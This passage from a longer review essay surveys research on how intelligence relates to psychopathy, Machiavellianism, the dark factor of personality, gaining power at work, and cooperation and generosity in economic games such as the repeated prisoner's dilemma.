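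The negative correlation with Factor 2 fits other research. People with lower intelligence scores commit more crime on average and tend to be more impulsive and aggressive, all of which raise a person's Factor 2 score. Cleverer offenders may also be caught less often, and the checklist, which counts criminal records, would then understate how antisocial they are. Charm, lying and self-importance have no such connection with low ability, because they don't require poor judgment or a lack of self-control.

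The negative average correlation doesn't support the compensatory hypothesis, which says that some people manipulate others because they lack the ability to succeed otherwise. If the hypothesis were right, manipulative characteristics would correlate negatively with intelligence, and they don't. A simpler explanation for the negative average is that people who reason well are somewhat better at controlling their impulses and staying out of trouble.

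In *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) set out to include the prisoners, patients and children whom O'Boyle and colleagues had left out. They found an average correlation of -.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, almost the same as Michels's figure. They also examined three psychiatric diagnoses that involve antisocial behavior. Antisocial personality disorder is diagnosed in adults who persistently violate other people's rights, often through crime, recklessness and deceit. Conduct disorder is its counterpart in children and adolescents, and includes bullying, theft and destroying property. Oppositional defiant disorder is milder, and involves angry, argumentative behavior and refusal to obey rules.

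In the published version of the analysis, intelligence correlates at -.13 with both antisocial personality disorder and conduct disorder. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues had expected these correlations to be stronger than the one for psychopathy, because the diagnoses depend more on behavior and less on personality. There is less evidence for antisocial personality disorder, for which an earlier version of the analysis used only 14 correlations and 2,151 people.

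Oppositional defiant disorder is slightly related to intelligence in the opposite direction, at .06. It is the least harmful of the three disorders, and a child can be diagnosed with it largely for arguing with adults. The result resembles Stanek and Ones's finding that intelligent people want slightly more freedom from other people's control, although a childhood diagnosis and a questionnaire about independence are very different measures.

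The same meta-analysis found that intelligence correlated .14 with the interpersonal characteristics of psychopathy, such as charm and lying, and -.16 with the affective ones, such as callousness, according to *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020). If these figures are right, more intelligent people are slightly more likely to be charming and deceitful and slightly less likely to be callous. But each average was based on only six to twelve correlations, and Michels's meta-analysis found no relation between intelligence and the interpersonal characteristics.

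If there is a positive correlation, verbal ability could explain it. *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* reports that men with higher interpersonal scores did better on several verbal tests, including listing words that begin with a given letter and explaining proverbs. This kind of fluency also correlates with trait dominance. An interviewer may find a prisoner who speaks well glib, but not an equally deceitful prisoner who struggles for words. Superficial charm is partly a skill, so a measure that includes it will correlate with ability even if intelligent people are no more willing to deceive.

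People with high interpersonal scores are also not necessarily more violent. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* found no relation between these scores and any type of aggressive behavior it measured. But the measure mostly captured aggression in the heat of the moment, so the result may not apply to people who use violence deliberately to get something.

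Research outside prisons also suggests that intelligent people behave somewhat less aggressively. *Study links men's higher intelligence to fewer abusive relationship behaviors* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which more intelligent men were less likely to abuse or coerce their partners. Less able men may turn to coercion because they have fewer other ways to keep a partner, which would fit the compensatory hypothesis, but the finding would fit equally well if intelligent men are better at settling arguments.

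### Abstract reasoning

General ability tests measure both reasoning and acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary. Manipulating people seems likely to depend more on reasoning, because a manipulator has to work out what others know, what they will do next and which of their own lies might contradict each other. The psychologist Christopher Kowalski has suggested that earlier studies missed a link between intelligence and Machiavellianism because they mostly used tests of acquired knowledge.

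Kowalski and colleagues tested 128 Polish high school students. According to PsyPost, a website that reports psychology research, the more Machiavellian students had higher fluid intelligence, while narcissism and psychopathy were not significantly related to it. Kowalski advised caution because the sample was small and the students' IQs were above average.

With 128 people, a correlation has to reach about .17 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the true correlation is smaller than that, a study of this size will either miss it or exaggerate it. Testing three traits also raised the chance of at least one false positive to as much as one in seven. The result justifies looking at more data, which Stanek and Ones provide.

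| Ability | Correlation with Machiavellianism (ρ) | Correlation with not being manipulative (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | .01 (17 samples, 3,247 people) | -.02 (46 samples, 14,658 people) |
| Fluid ability | .20 (3 samples, 1,070 people) | .09 (53 samples, 71,738 people) |
| Induction | .13 (4 samples, 72,153 people) | .08 (132 samples, 123,436 people) |

*Corrected correlations from Stanek and Ones.*

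The correlation between fluid ability and Machiavellianism is .20 (90% confidence interval .10 to .30), which is medium-sized by Stanek and Ones's benchmarks, but it comes from three samples. Other researchers have begun to rely on it. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress*, for instance, cites it as evidence of a link without mentioning the number of samples.

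The .13 for induction is based on many more people, over 72,000, but nearly all of them probably came from one very large sample. Several other traits in Stanek and Ones's results for induction, such as curiosity and politeness, have totals between 72,000 and 74,000, which suggests that the same sample supplied nearly all the data for each. If so, the .13 is a precise result for one group of people who answered one questionnaire, and we can't tell whether a different questionnaire would produce it too.

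There are other reasons to doubt that the link is as strong as .20. People who score high on fluid ability usually score high on general mental ability too. If good reasoners were noticeably more Machiavellian, generally intelligent people should be at least a little more Machiavellian as well, unless people with more acquired knowledge were less so, which is possible but not established. Michels also compared verbal tests with nonverbal ones such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. The nonverbal tests largely measure fluid reasoning, but he found no meaningful difference between the two types in their correlations with the dark traits.

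The right-hand column of the table adds an apparent contradiction to the puzzle. Good reasoners score higher on Machiavellianism, but also on scales of *not* being manipulative.

The two figures differ partly because they come mostly from different people. Three samples can show a positive correlation while 53 others show the opposite tendency, especially if the three consist of an unusual group. The results for non-manipulation also vary a good deal. The 80% credibility interval for its correlation with fluid ability runs from -.06 to .25, so in some settings good reasoners may be slightly more manipulative than average.

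The questionnaires also differ in content, because Machiavellianism scales ask about more than manipulation. The inventory used in *Climbing the Dark Ladder* measures antagonism (disregarding other people's needs), agency (for example, being someone others rely on to get things done) and planfulness (for example, thinking through the consequences before deciding). A conscientious hospital manager could score well above average on agency and planfulness without deceiving anyone. If good reasoners score higher on those two parts and lower on antagonism, their total could be high even though they manipulate people less.

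Some arithmetic suggests that this explains only part of the difference. Suppose that a Machiavellianism score consists in equal parts of manipulativeness and something unrelated to it, such as planning. If not being manipulative correlates at .09 with fluid ability, then manipulativeness correlates at -.09. For the total score to correlate at .20, the other ingredient would need a correlation with fluid ability of

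√2 × .20 + .09 ≈ .37

That is higher than any positive correlation Stanek and Ones report between fluid ability and a personality trait. Even need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking, correlates at only .23. Planning also seems unlikely to be the missing factor, because cautiousness, which sounds similar, correlates at -.07 with fluid ability.

If the true correlation with Machiavellianism were .10, the bottom of the confidence interval, instead of .20, the other ingredient would need a correlation of only about .23. The contradiction is therefore much easier to explain if the true correlation is well below .20. The non-manipulation scales are also more relevant to whether good reasoners manipulate people more, since they concern manipulation itself and cover 67 times as many people. They suggest that good reasoners are, if anything, slightly less manipulative.

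### The dark factor

The dark factor, D, is what the dark traits have in common, so its correlation with intelligence would be more informative than another correlation for a single trait. Few studies have measured general mental ability together with either D or the broader set of undesirable traits that organizational psychologists study. *Personality and good business judgement* notes that nearly all research on personality and intelligence has concentrated on ordinary traits, such as the Big Five.

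We can make a rough estimate from the three traits that have been studied most. If three traits have correlations r₁, r₂ and r₃ with intelligence, and correlate with each other at m on average, then the correlation between their combined score and intelligence is

(r₁ + r₂ + r₃) / √(3 + 6m)

Michels's averages are .024, .025 and -.075. If we assume m is .5, the result is about -.01, and other plausible values of m hardly change it. We could instead use Machiavellianism alone, because Moshagen and colleagues found that their Machiavellianism items had nothing in common beyond D. That gives .02.

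Both estimates could be wrong. Many of the psychopathy samples consist of prisoners, and Moshagen and colleagues built D from 12 traits, most of which have no meta-analysis. One of the 12 is sadism, which Erceg and colleagues found to correlate at -.24 with intelligence. If the crueler traits generally correlate negatively with intelligence, D probably does too, though more weakly.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change* summarizes studies in which people with high D scores tended to regard truth as a matter of power, trusted their intuition and felt little need for their beliefs to match the evidence. They were also worse at telling fake news from real news. Someone with these habits could do badly on a reasoning task with politically charged material and still do well on number series, so studies of D and ability need tests with neutral content.

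## What intelligence and manipulativeness do for gaining power

More intelligent people are somewhat more likely to end up in charge of other people. Selfish and combative people don't seem to have the same advantage, at least in the American workplaces that researchers have studied. These findings don't show what either group wanted.

### Tested and perceived intelligence

*Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples and estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at .27, or .21 without a correction for range restriction. "Leadership" here includes both becoming a leader and being seen by others as a good one.

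The result depends on how researchers measured intelligence. Some studies tested participants, while others had people judge how intelligent the participants seemed. Judge and colleagues' meta-analysis found that perceived intelligence was more strongly related to leadership than tested intelligence was. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) cites a correlation of .17 from that meta-analysis between tested intelligence and outcomes such as how effective a leader seems to others. With a correlation of .17, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen leaders would get the better rating about 55% of the time.

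Perceived intelligence may be more strongly related to leadership than measured intelligence is because people infer intelligence from success. Someone who sees a colleague run a meeting well may decide that she must be clever. Studies of historical rulers are especially prone to this problem. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* reports a correlation of .67 between rated intelligence and leadership among 342 European monarchs, but notes that the raters knew whom they were rating. They may have rated a king as more intelligent because they knew he had won his wars.

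Seeming clever can help a person gain power. *Predictors of leadership* (Antonakis, 2009) separates traits that make leaders effective from traits that only make people look like leaders, such as height. It borrows an example from Plato, in which a sailor becomes captain because he is taller and stronger than the others, although he knows little about navigation. If employers promote people who merely sound intelligent, perceived intelligence will predict rank even where ability doesn't. To measure the effect of ability itself, we need test scores, preferably from before people started their careers.

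### Childhood ability and later jobs

Daly, Egan and O'Reilly (2015), in *Childhood General Cognitive Ability Predicts Leadership Role Occupancy*, used childhood test scores for about 17,000 working people from two representative British cohorts. The participants took tests of verbal skill and reasoning at the age of 10 or 11, according to Business Insider's *Kids with this characteristic are more likely to become future leaders*. In their 30s and 40s they said whether they supervised any employees and, if so, how many. Because they took the tests as children, experience of managing people can't have raised their scores.

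On average, each additional standard deviation of childhood ability was associated with a 6.2 percentage point higher chance of holding a leadership role. In the first cohort, 37.3% of people who scored one standard deviation above average as children held such a role, compared with 25.4% of those who scored one standard deviation below. In the second cohort, the figures were 27.8% and 15.1%. People with higher childhood scores also supervised more employees.

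To compare these results with the correlations for personality traits, we can use the approximation

r ≈ b / √(p(1 - p))

where b is the change in probability for each standard deviation of ability and p is the share of people in leadership roles. If p lies halfway between the two percentages in each cohort, r is about .13 in the first and .15 in the second. The people in leadership roles would have averaged roughly four to six IQ points more than the others. That is a small difference, though slightly larger than most of those between intelligence and the wish to take charge.

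Daly and colleagues found that education explained part of the association. Able children tend to stay in education longer, and many employers require a degree for management jobs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Can Leadership Potential be Predicted at Age 10?* quotes the researchers as finding the result "perhaps unsurprising", since modern organizations are cognitively demanding. Both explanations concern what able people can do and which jobs are open to them, and would hold even if able people were no keener than others on giving orders.

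Supervising somebody is also a modest kind of power. In the yes-or-no figures, a shop assistant who trains one new colleague may count the same as a chief executive.

### Leaders who are much cleverer than their groups

Ability may stop helping at some point. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that a leader's influence depends on how many people in the group can follow what he says, and on how many are clever enough to criticize him. In his model, people understand a leader who is up to one standard deviation above them in intelligence. If ability in the group follows a bell curve and the leader is z standard deviations above its average, his influence depends on

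Φ(z) - Φ(z - 1) - [1 - Φ(z)]

where Φ(z) is the share of the group with scores below z. The first two terms give the share who are less intelligent than the leader but close enough to understand him. The bracket gives the share who are more intelligent than he is. As z rises, the leader has fewer critics, but he also loses people who can follow him. The expression reaches its maximum at z = 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. On an IQ scale, that is 18 points. The best leader for a team with an average IQ of 106 would therefore have an IQ of about 124.

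Antonakis and colleagues tested this prediction on middle managers, most of them from multinational companies. The managers took a 12-minute intelligence test, and their subordinates, peers and bosses rated how they led. Of 379 managers, 171 had complete data. On eight of the ten scales for constructive leadership, such as inspiring people and setting a strategy, ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and were clearly falling by about 128. The researchers had also expected ineffective leadership, such as leaving subordinates to fend for themselves, to show the opposite pattern, but it didn't.

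More data support the rise than the fall. The managers' average IQ was about 111, with a standard deviation of about 12, so if scores followed a bell curve, only about 15 of the 171 would have scored above 128. The theory also assumes that very clever leaders won't simplify what they say, or will sound condescending if they try, so a leader who could explain things simply without annoying anyone would avoid the penalty.

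These were also ratings of behavior, and the managers all already had their jobs, so the ratings don't show that the cleverest managers had less power or got worse results. American presidents may illustrate the difference between how leaders are rated and how well they perform. Antonakis and colleagues write that more brilliant presidents tended to perform better in office, but the brightest won their elections by the narrowest margins.

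### Motivation among senior officers

Among people near the top of an organization, motivation may predict success better than intelligence does. For *General intelligence, personality traits, and motivation as predictors of performance*, Young and Dulewicz (2024) sent a survey to all 381 senior officers in the British navy, and 80% responded. They took measures of the officers' performance, potential and speed of promotion from the navy's own appraisal system. Motivation predicted these outcomes better than general intelligence or personality did.

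In *Anchoring Talent Decisions in Science*, an article for SHL, whose tests the study used, Mike Young says that officers need a certain level of intelligence to be effective, but that beyond this level other things matter more. That is plausible, but the navy had already chosen these officers for senior posts, partly for qualities related to intelligence, which makes any remaining effect of intelligence harder to detect. The officers also completed the motivation questionnaire at the time of the study, so some may have been more motivated because their careers had gone well.

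Young names achievement, drive and resilience as the motives that distinguished the officers who rose faster. Someone can want very much to do a job well without caring whether it involves command, so the study doesn't show that the navy promotes power-hungry people. It does suggest that two equally able officers can have quite different careers. *Being Smart Is Not Enough* similarly finds that personality and vocational interests helped predict the status and success of civilian leaders and entrepreneurs, beyond what cognitive ability predicted.

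### Whether manipulative people are good at manipulating

Machiavellianism scales don't show whether people who approve of manipulation are good at it. A successful manipulator needs some idea of what other people feel and what will influence them. Psychologists study part of this skill as emotional intelligence, the ability to recognize, understand and manage one's own and other people's emotions. They measure it with ability tests or questionnaires.

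*The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) pooled 13 samples with 4,748 people and found a corrected correlation of -.29 between emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism. More Machiavellian people tended to have less of the skill that manipulation seems to require. Psychopathy correlated with emotional intelligence at -.17, and narcissism was unrelated to it.

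The type of measure made little difference, with a correlation of -.31 for the tests and -.27 for the questionnaires. This is reassuring because the two types agree poorly. If Machiavellian people had just described themselves as unfeeling, the correlation should have been strong for the questionnaires and weak for the tests. Miao and colleagues also found no sign that missing unpublished studies had distorted the result for Machiavellianism.

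A correlation of -.29 is nearly large by the standards of this research. People two standard deviations above average in Machiavellianism would score, on average, 0.58 standard deviations below average in emotional intelligence. About 27% of them would still be above average in emotional intelligence, compared with 50% if the two traits were unrelated.

Machiavellian people may read others better than their negative correlation with emotional intelligence suggests. Miao and colleagues regard empathy as a core part of emotional intelligence, and some definitions of empathy include sharing another person's feelings as well as recognizing them. A con man may see that his victim is frightened and feel nothing himself. If a measure of emotional intelligence lowers his score for not sharing the fear, some of the correlation comes from his indifference, which his Machiavellianism score already reflects.

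Recognizing emotions is also only part of understanding what other people think and feel. A card player may be good at working out what his opponent believes about his hand and still not notice that she is upset. Emotional intelligence is a poor guide to this more calculating skill, so the correlation doesn't show whether Machiavellian people are better or worse at it than others. But it is evidence against the idea that they are good at understanding people in general.

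Machiavellian people's results at work don't suggest a hidden talent either. Miao and colleagues cite earlier meta-analyses in which people who were more Machiavellian performed worse in their jobs and did more to harm their employers.

### Disagreeable people at work

Poor performers can still get promoted, so we also need studies of who gains power. In *People with disagreeable personalities ... do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) followed people from university into their careers. Disagreeableness is broader than Machiavellianism, but it includes deceiving and manipulating others for one's own gain.

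The participants had completed a personality questionnaire as undergraduates or business students. About 14 years later, 457 of them reported how much influence they had at work, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they ranked. A second study followed another 214 people and also asked 540 of their coworkers about them. The coworkers' ratings of the participants' power agreed well with the participants' own.

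Disagreeableness barely predicted power. Its standardized coefficients, which can be read much like correlations, were .05 in the first study and .02 in the second. Extraversion, which includes being assertive and sociable, had coefficients of .25 and .24. Anderson and colleagues also tested whether a moderate amount of disagreeableness was best, and whether disagreeableness helped men or people in organizations with an aggressive, selfish culture, but found none of these effects.

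In the second study, they looked for an explanation in what people did at work.

| Behavior at work | Example | Correlation with power | Correlation with earlier disagreeableness | Correlation with earlier extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-aggressive | Intimidating others | .21 | .22 | .14 |
| Political | Building alliances with influential people | .49 | -.09 | .37 |
| Communal | Caring about others' well-being | .36 | -.23 | .21 |
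| Competent | Being highly effective at the job | .45 | -.11 | .28 |

*Correlations from Anderson and colleagues' second study. The -.09 and -.11 do not differ reliably from zero.*

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and considerate, which was associated with having less. Anderson and colleagues estimated the contribution of intimidation at .11 and that of reduced generosity at -.16, so the two roughly canceled out.

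Office politics had the strongest relation to power in the table, and disagreeable people did no more of it than others. Anderson and colleagues use "political" to mean persuasion and alliance-building, without implying exploitation. Much of what looks like scheming may be persuasion and alliance-building, which a friendly person can do at least as well as a disagreeable one.

The explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers measured behavior and power at the same time. People who already have power may find it easier to intimidate others, and coworkers may describe a powerful colleague as more competent because she is powerful.

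The main result does not rule out a small advantage for disagreeable people. In the larger study, the 95% confidence interval for disagreeableness ran from -.04 to .14, and its upper end is about as large as the association between childhood ability and leadership in Daly and colleagues' first cohort. The participants had attended selective American universities. Disagreeableness might be more useful in a criminal gang or for keeping power, but the study tested neither.

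### Dominance and prestige

Intimidation and competence both went with power in Anderson and colleagues' study. This fits the theory in *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) that people gain rank either through dominance, in the narrower sense of force and intimidation, or through prestige. The paper's two studies provide evidence that the strategies are distinct and that both can bring rank and influence. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, a review of later research, reports the same for Western societies and small traditional communities, but notes that some researchers disagree.

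*Rebels with a cause?* describes dominance as a less effective way of claiming influence when others can choose whether to grant it, because people tend to dislike those who intimidate them. A foreman who threatens to fire anyone who argues will get obedience, but his workers would probably not vote for him. People become more willing to accept dominant leaders when the economy is uncertain or their group is competing with another.

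Intelligence is more likely to bring power through prestige than through intimidation, because intelligent people acquire valued skills and knowledge more easily. In Anderson and colleagues' table, competent behavior is about twice as strongly related to power as intimidation is. Intelligent people also score slightly lower than others on the trait that Stanek and Ones call grandiosity and intimidation, so there is little sign that they prefer to gain power by intimidating others.

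The evidence that intelligent people gain rank by earning respect rather than by intimidation is mostly indirect, and one direct test goes against it. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found that neither prestige nor dominance was related to knowledge of the task. Perhaps group members give prestige to whoever sounds knowledgeable, much as people overestimate the intelligence of successful leaders. Intelligence could also make someone better at intimidation, which requires judging whom one can safely threaten. Earned respect is still the better guess for how a very intelligent person came to be in charge, but the research gives it only modest support.

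### Gaining power without wanting it more

Intelligent people could hold more power simply because they want it slightly more. The numbers make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. If ability led to leadership only by making people more dominant, in the sense of liking to take charge, then

correlation of ability with leadership = correlation of ability with dominance × correlation of dominance with leadership

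The correlation on the left is about .13 in Daly and colleagues' first cohort, and Stanek and Ones put the correlation between ability and dominance at .10. The remaining correlation would have to be .13/.10, or 1.3, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1.

A more realistic value would be about .25, which is how strongly extraversion predicted power in Anderson and colleagues' studies. The wish to take charge would then account for .10 × .25 = .025, or about a fifth of the association between ability and leadership. If we instead set the correlation between ability and dominance at .24, the top of Stanek and Ones's 80% credibility interval, the wish to take charge would account for a little under half. The rest would have to come from other things, such as education and doing the job well.

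This calculation combines studies of different people, and a dominance scale misses some reasons for wanting to lead, such as a sense of duty. Still, the calculation shows how ability can raise a person's chances of having power much more than it raises their desire for it.

Strong evidence from large, representative samples shows that people who score higher on intelligence tests are more likely to hold leadership roles decades later. The evidence that intelligence causes this difference is weaker, because researchers cannot assign children different levels of intelligence and compare their careers. Some results also count against a link between ability and power. Among 317 graduates studied by Anderson and colleagues, university grades did not significantly predict power (a coefficient of -.10, with a confidence interval from -.21 to .01). However, grades are only a rough measure of ability,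 and these graduates had all been able enough to get into a selective university.

Nearly all of this research concerns organizations in which somebody else decides whom to promote. Ability and a good reputation matter a lot there, and employers can dismiss a bully. We know much less about how much intelligence helps people who try to take power without anyone's consent.

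## Whether more intelligent people are more cooperative, generous and honest

More intelligent people don't describe themselves as kinder than less intelligent people do. But they learn to cooperate more in games played repeatedly with the same partner, and in Sweden they are noticeably more likely to give to charity and to vote. Perhaps they are better at pursuing their own long-run interest, which often requires cooperation. Or intelligence may make people kinder, for example by helping them understand what others need. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how intelligent people behave when kindness requires a sacrifice and can't benefit them later.

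### Compassion, politeness and trust

Stanek and Ones report a positive correlation between general mental ability and compassion, but it depends on one survey. Across 17 samples with 357,568 people, the corrected correlation is .26, which would mean that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the more compassionate about 58% of the time. The Project Talent survey supplied more than 99% of those people. When Stanek and Ones removed it, the correlation fell to -.01 in the remaining 16 samples, which contain 3,021 people.

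The reversal occurs because Project Talent is so large that its result almost entirely determines the average. Before the correction for unreliable tests, the average is .21, and it would still have rounded to .21 if the other 16 samples had shown a strong negative correlation of -.50. The 80% credibility interval runs from .24 to .28 with Project Talent and from -.18 to .17 without it.

One reason to doubt the Project Talent result is that the survey's abler students seem to have described themselves favorably in many other ways. Leaving out the survey weakens intelligence's correlation with industriousness from .32 to .13, with liking order from .17 to -.03, and with being uneven-tempered from -.29 to -.08. Perhaps the abler students were better at spotting which answers looked good. Weaker readers may also have answered some questions nearly at random, and random answers average out near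 the middle of the scale, below where most people place themselves on compassion. Either would produce a correlation between intelligence and compassion even if the abler students cared no more about others.

The remaining 16 samples are small, but their 90% confidence interval runs from -.08 to .06, well below .26. In data from about 42,000 people, compassion correlates slightly negatively with fluid ability. The best estimate of the correlation between compassion and intelligence is therefore about zero, and the results for related traits are mostly similar.

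| Trait | Correlation with general mental ability (ρ) | 80% credibility interval | Samples | People | Correlation with fluid ability (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | -.01 | -.18 to .17 | 16 | 3,021 | -.07 |
| Politeness | .00 | -.10 to .10 | 15 | 7,747 | .02 |
| Cooperation | .00 | -.05 to .05 | 22 | 9,513 | -.03 |
| Modesty | -.13 | -.22 to -.03 | 21 | 18,561 | -.05 |
| Trust | .09 | -.08 to .25 | 67 | 22,517 | .11 |

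*Corrected correlations from Stanek and Ones, without Project Talent.*

The interval for cooperation is unusually narrow, so intelligent people probably describe themselves as about average in cooperativeness almost everywhere. They are somewhat less modest, but this needn't be a moral failing, since a student who comes top of every class can't truthfully say she is nothing special.

Trust is the only trait in the table with a positive correlation with intelligence worth mentioning. It is partly a belief about other people, and an intelligent person may trust others because they have treated her well or because she is good at choosing whom to rely on. Neither would make her kinder, but trust could still make her more cooperative, since someone who expects to be cheated has little reason to cooperate.

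### When cooperation pays

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied how groups with different levels of ability behave when they have the opportunity for profitable cooperation. Their main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs for each round:

- **T = 50**, the temptation, for a player who defects while the other cooperates.
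- **R = 48**, the reward, for each player if both cooperate.
- **P = 25**, the punishment, for each player if both defect.
- **S = 12**, for a player who cooperates while the other defects.

In a single round, defecting always pays better. It earns 50 instead of 48 if the other player cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if he defects. Repetition changes this because a player who defects now may lose his partner's cooperation later.

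Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ (delta) of another round with the same partner, and that both players will cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for the rest of the game. A player who keeps cooperating can expect a total of

R + δR + δ²R + ... = R / (1 - δ)

A player who defects immediately gets the temptation once and the punishment in every later round:

T + δP / (1 - δ)

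Cooperating is at least as profitable if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 - δ) gives R ≥ T - δ(T - P), or

δ ≥ (T - R) / (T - P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/25, so cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 8%. In the main experiment the chance was 75%, which gives an average game of four rounds. A pair that always cooperated would earn 192 units each on average, while a player who defected from the start against a partner of this kind would earn 125.

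The threshold is above zero whenever the temptation exceeds the reward, so cooperation can't be sustained this way in a game that is certain to have only one round. The threshold also rises with the gains from cheating. If the temptation were 80 instead of 50, the threshold would be 32/55, or about .58. A 75% chance of another round would still be enough, but a 50% chance would not.

Meeting the threshold doesn't make cooperation safe, because some partners may defect whatever happens. Let q be the share of partners who cooperate until someone defects, and suppose the rest always defect. At a 75% chance of another round, a player who also cooperates conditionally averages 48 units per round with the cooperative partners and 21.75 with the others. Someone who always defects averages 31.25 and 25. The two strategies earn the same when

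48q + 21.75(1 - q) = 31.25q + 25(1 - q)

which gives a q of about .16. Conditional cooperation therefore pays if at least one partner in six does the same. At a 50% chance of another round, the required share is about 38%, even though the chance is still far above the .08 threshold.

### Players sorted by reasoning ability

Proto and colleagues recruited university students who had not taken any game theory classes. On the first day, the students tried to solve 30 of Raven's matrices, with 30 seconds for each. Two days later they came back, the higher-scoring half for one session and the lower-scoring half for another. The researchers didn't tell the students how they had chosen the groups, and when they later asked about 100 of them to guess, only one or two mentioned intelligence. In each 45-minute session, students played one repeated game after another, always with a new partner from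 the same group.

The two groups cooperated about equally often at first, then gradually diverged. By the end, cooperation had reached 80 to 90% in the higher-scoring group and was still around 40% in the lower-scoring one.

The similar start counts against the idea that the abler students were kinder, because a kinder group should have cooperated more from the beginning, when nobody yet knew how the others would play. When the researchers sorted people by agreeableness instead, the more agreeable group did cooperate more in the first round. It was about 10% more cooperative, though the difference was small in the long run. The two ability groups were also about equally likely to say afterwards that they had cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice.

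Proto and colleagues attribute the difference to goal neglect, which is failing to follow a rule that one knows and can state. In one test, people see pairs of letters and numbers and read out only the letters on one side, until a minus sign tells them to switch sides. People with lower intelligence scores more often keep reading from the same side. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equivalent mistake is to defect after a round in which both players cooperated, which gains two units immediately but risks losing much more later. Students with lower scores did this more often.

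Such lapses made up only about 2.5% of the choices that followed mutual cooperation, but small differences in their frequency can have large effects. If each player has a 1% chance of lapsing in any round, two players will get through four rounds without a lapse about 92% of the time. If the chance is 5%, that falls to about 66%. A student whose partner has just defected for no apparent reason may also be warier of the next partner.

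To test this explanation, Proto and colleagues had other students play a stag hunt. In this game, two players earn 48 each if both hunt the stag, while a player who hunts the hare gets 25 whatever the other does. Players therefore have no temptation to abandon a partner who is hunting the stag. Both ability groups soon cooperated and kept cooperating.

Defecting doesn't seem to have benefited the lower-scoring students either. From the choices in the last five games, Proto and colleagues estimated that 44% of the lower-scoring students always defected, compared with 4% of the higher-scoring ones. Even in the lower-scoring group, students who always defected could expect about 29 units per round, while conditional cooperators could expect about 36. Some of the difference in defection between the groups was due to practice, because higher-scoring students decided faster and played more rounds.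 When the researchers compared games at similar levels of experience, 43% of the lower-scoring students and 21% of the higher-scoring ones always defected.

In this game, the higher-scoring students' choices fit long-run self-interest much better than kindness or principle. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was generally low in both groups, although it rose in one higher-scoring session. By the end, about 60% of the higher-scoring students always defected and the other 40% cooperated conditionally. The two strategies should earn the same when 38% of students cooperate conditionally, and in this group they did earn almost the same. Only 23% of the lower-scoring students cooperated conditionally, so defecting was more profitable in their group.

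### How ability affects partners and groups

Proto and colleagues found no sign that more able students exploited less able ones when students of all abilities played in the same sessions. Cooperation rose among both higher and lower scorers, and their earnings converged. The cooperation rate was about 14 percentage points lower in sessions made up only of lower scorers than in the mixed ones. More able students responded to defection with defection at least as reliably as others did, and the researchers suggest that this taught their partners to cooperate.

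Players in these sessions didn't know each other's scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that revealing scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners who scored lower. They also tried a game in which two players do best by agreeing but prefer different agreements, like friends who want to eat together but disagree about the restaurant. When each player's payoff was similar under the two agreements, the more intelligent players used the scores to try to force the agreement they preferred. So more intelligent people may cooperate partly because they expect cooperation in return, and they become less accommodating when that expectation changes.

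Evidence from whole groups supports the same conclusion as the sorted sessions, though less directly. According to Proto and colleagues, Jones (2008) compared prisoner's dilemma experiments at different universities and found that cooperation was 5 to 8% higher for every additional 100 points in a university's average SAT score. But students at those universities also differ in wealth, background and other ways that could explain the result. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel found that a pair's average score on Raven's matrices helped predict whether both players would cooperate. Players with higher scores were also more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round.

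### Games played once

In a one-round game, players have no strategic reason to cooperate. More intelligent players should keep more of the money if intelligence mainly helps people pursue their own interest, and give more away if it makes people kinder.

Laboratory studies disagree on whether more intelligent people give more or less. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) lists nine such studies, including studies of the dictator game and the public goods game. Four found that more intelligent people gave less, three found that they gave more, and two found no relation. One of the four, Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013), used a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so players had no later round to consider.

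Counting results like this ignores the size and quality of the studies, but the disagreement isn't surprising. In *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled 770 studies of 51 personality traits and found average correlations of only -.18 to .26 with behavior in economic games. They also cite research in which people's behavior in one game correlated at about .40 with their behavior in another, so someone who is generous in a dictator game may be stingy in a public goods game. If even traits such as agreeableness predict behavior this weakly, small studies of intelligence will often get different results by chance.

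Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, gave 1,000 trainee truck drivers several ability tests and economic tasks, including a trust game. Trainees with higher ability scores sent more money to a stranger when they moved first. When they moved second, they returned more than others did if the stranger had sent a lot, and less if the stranger had sent little.

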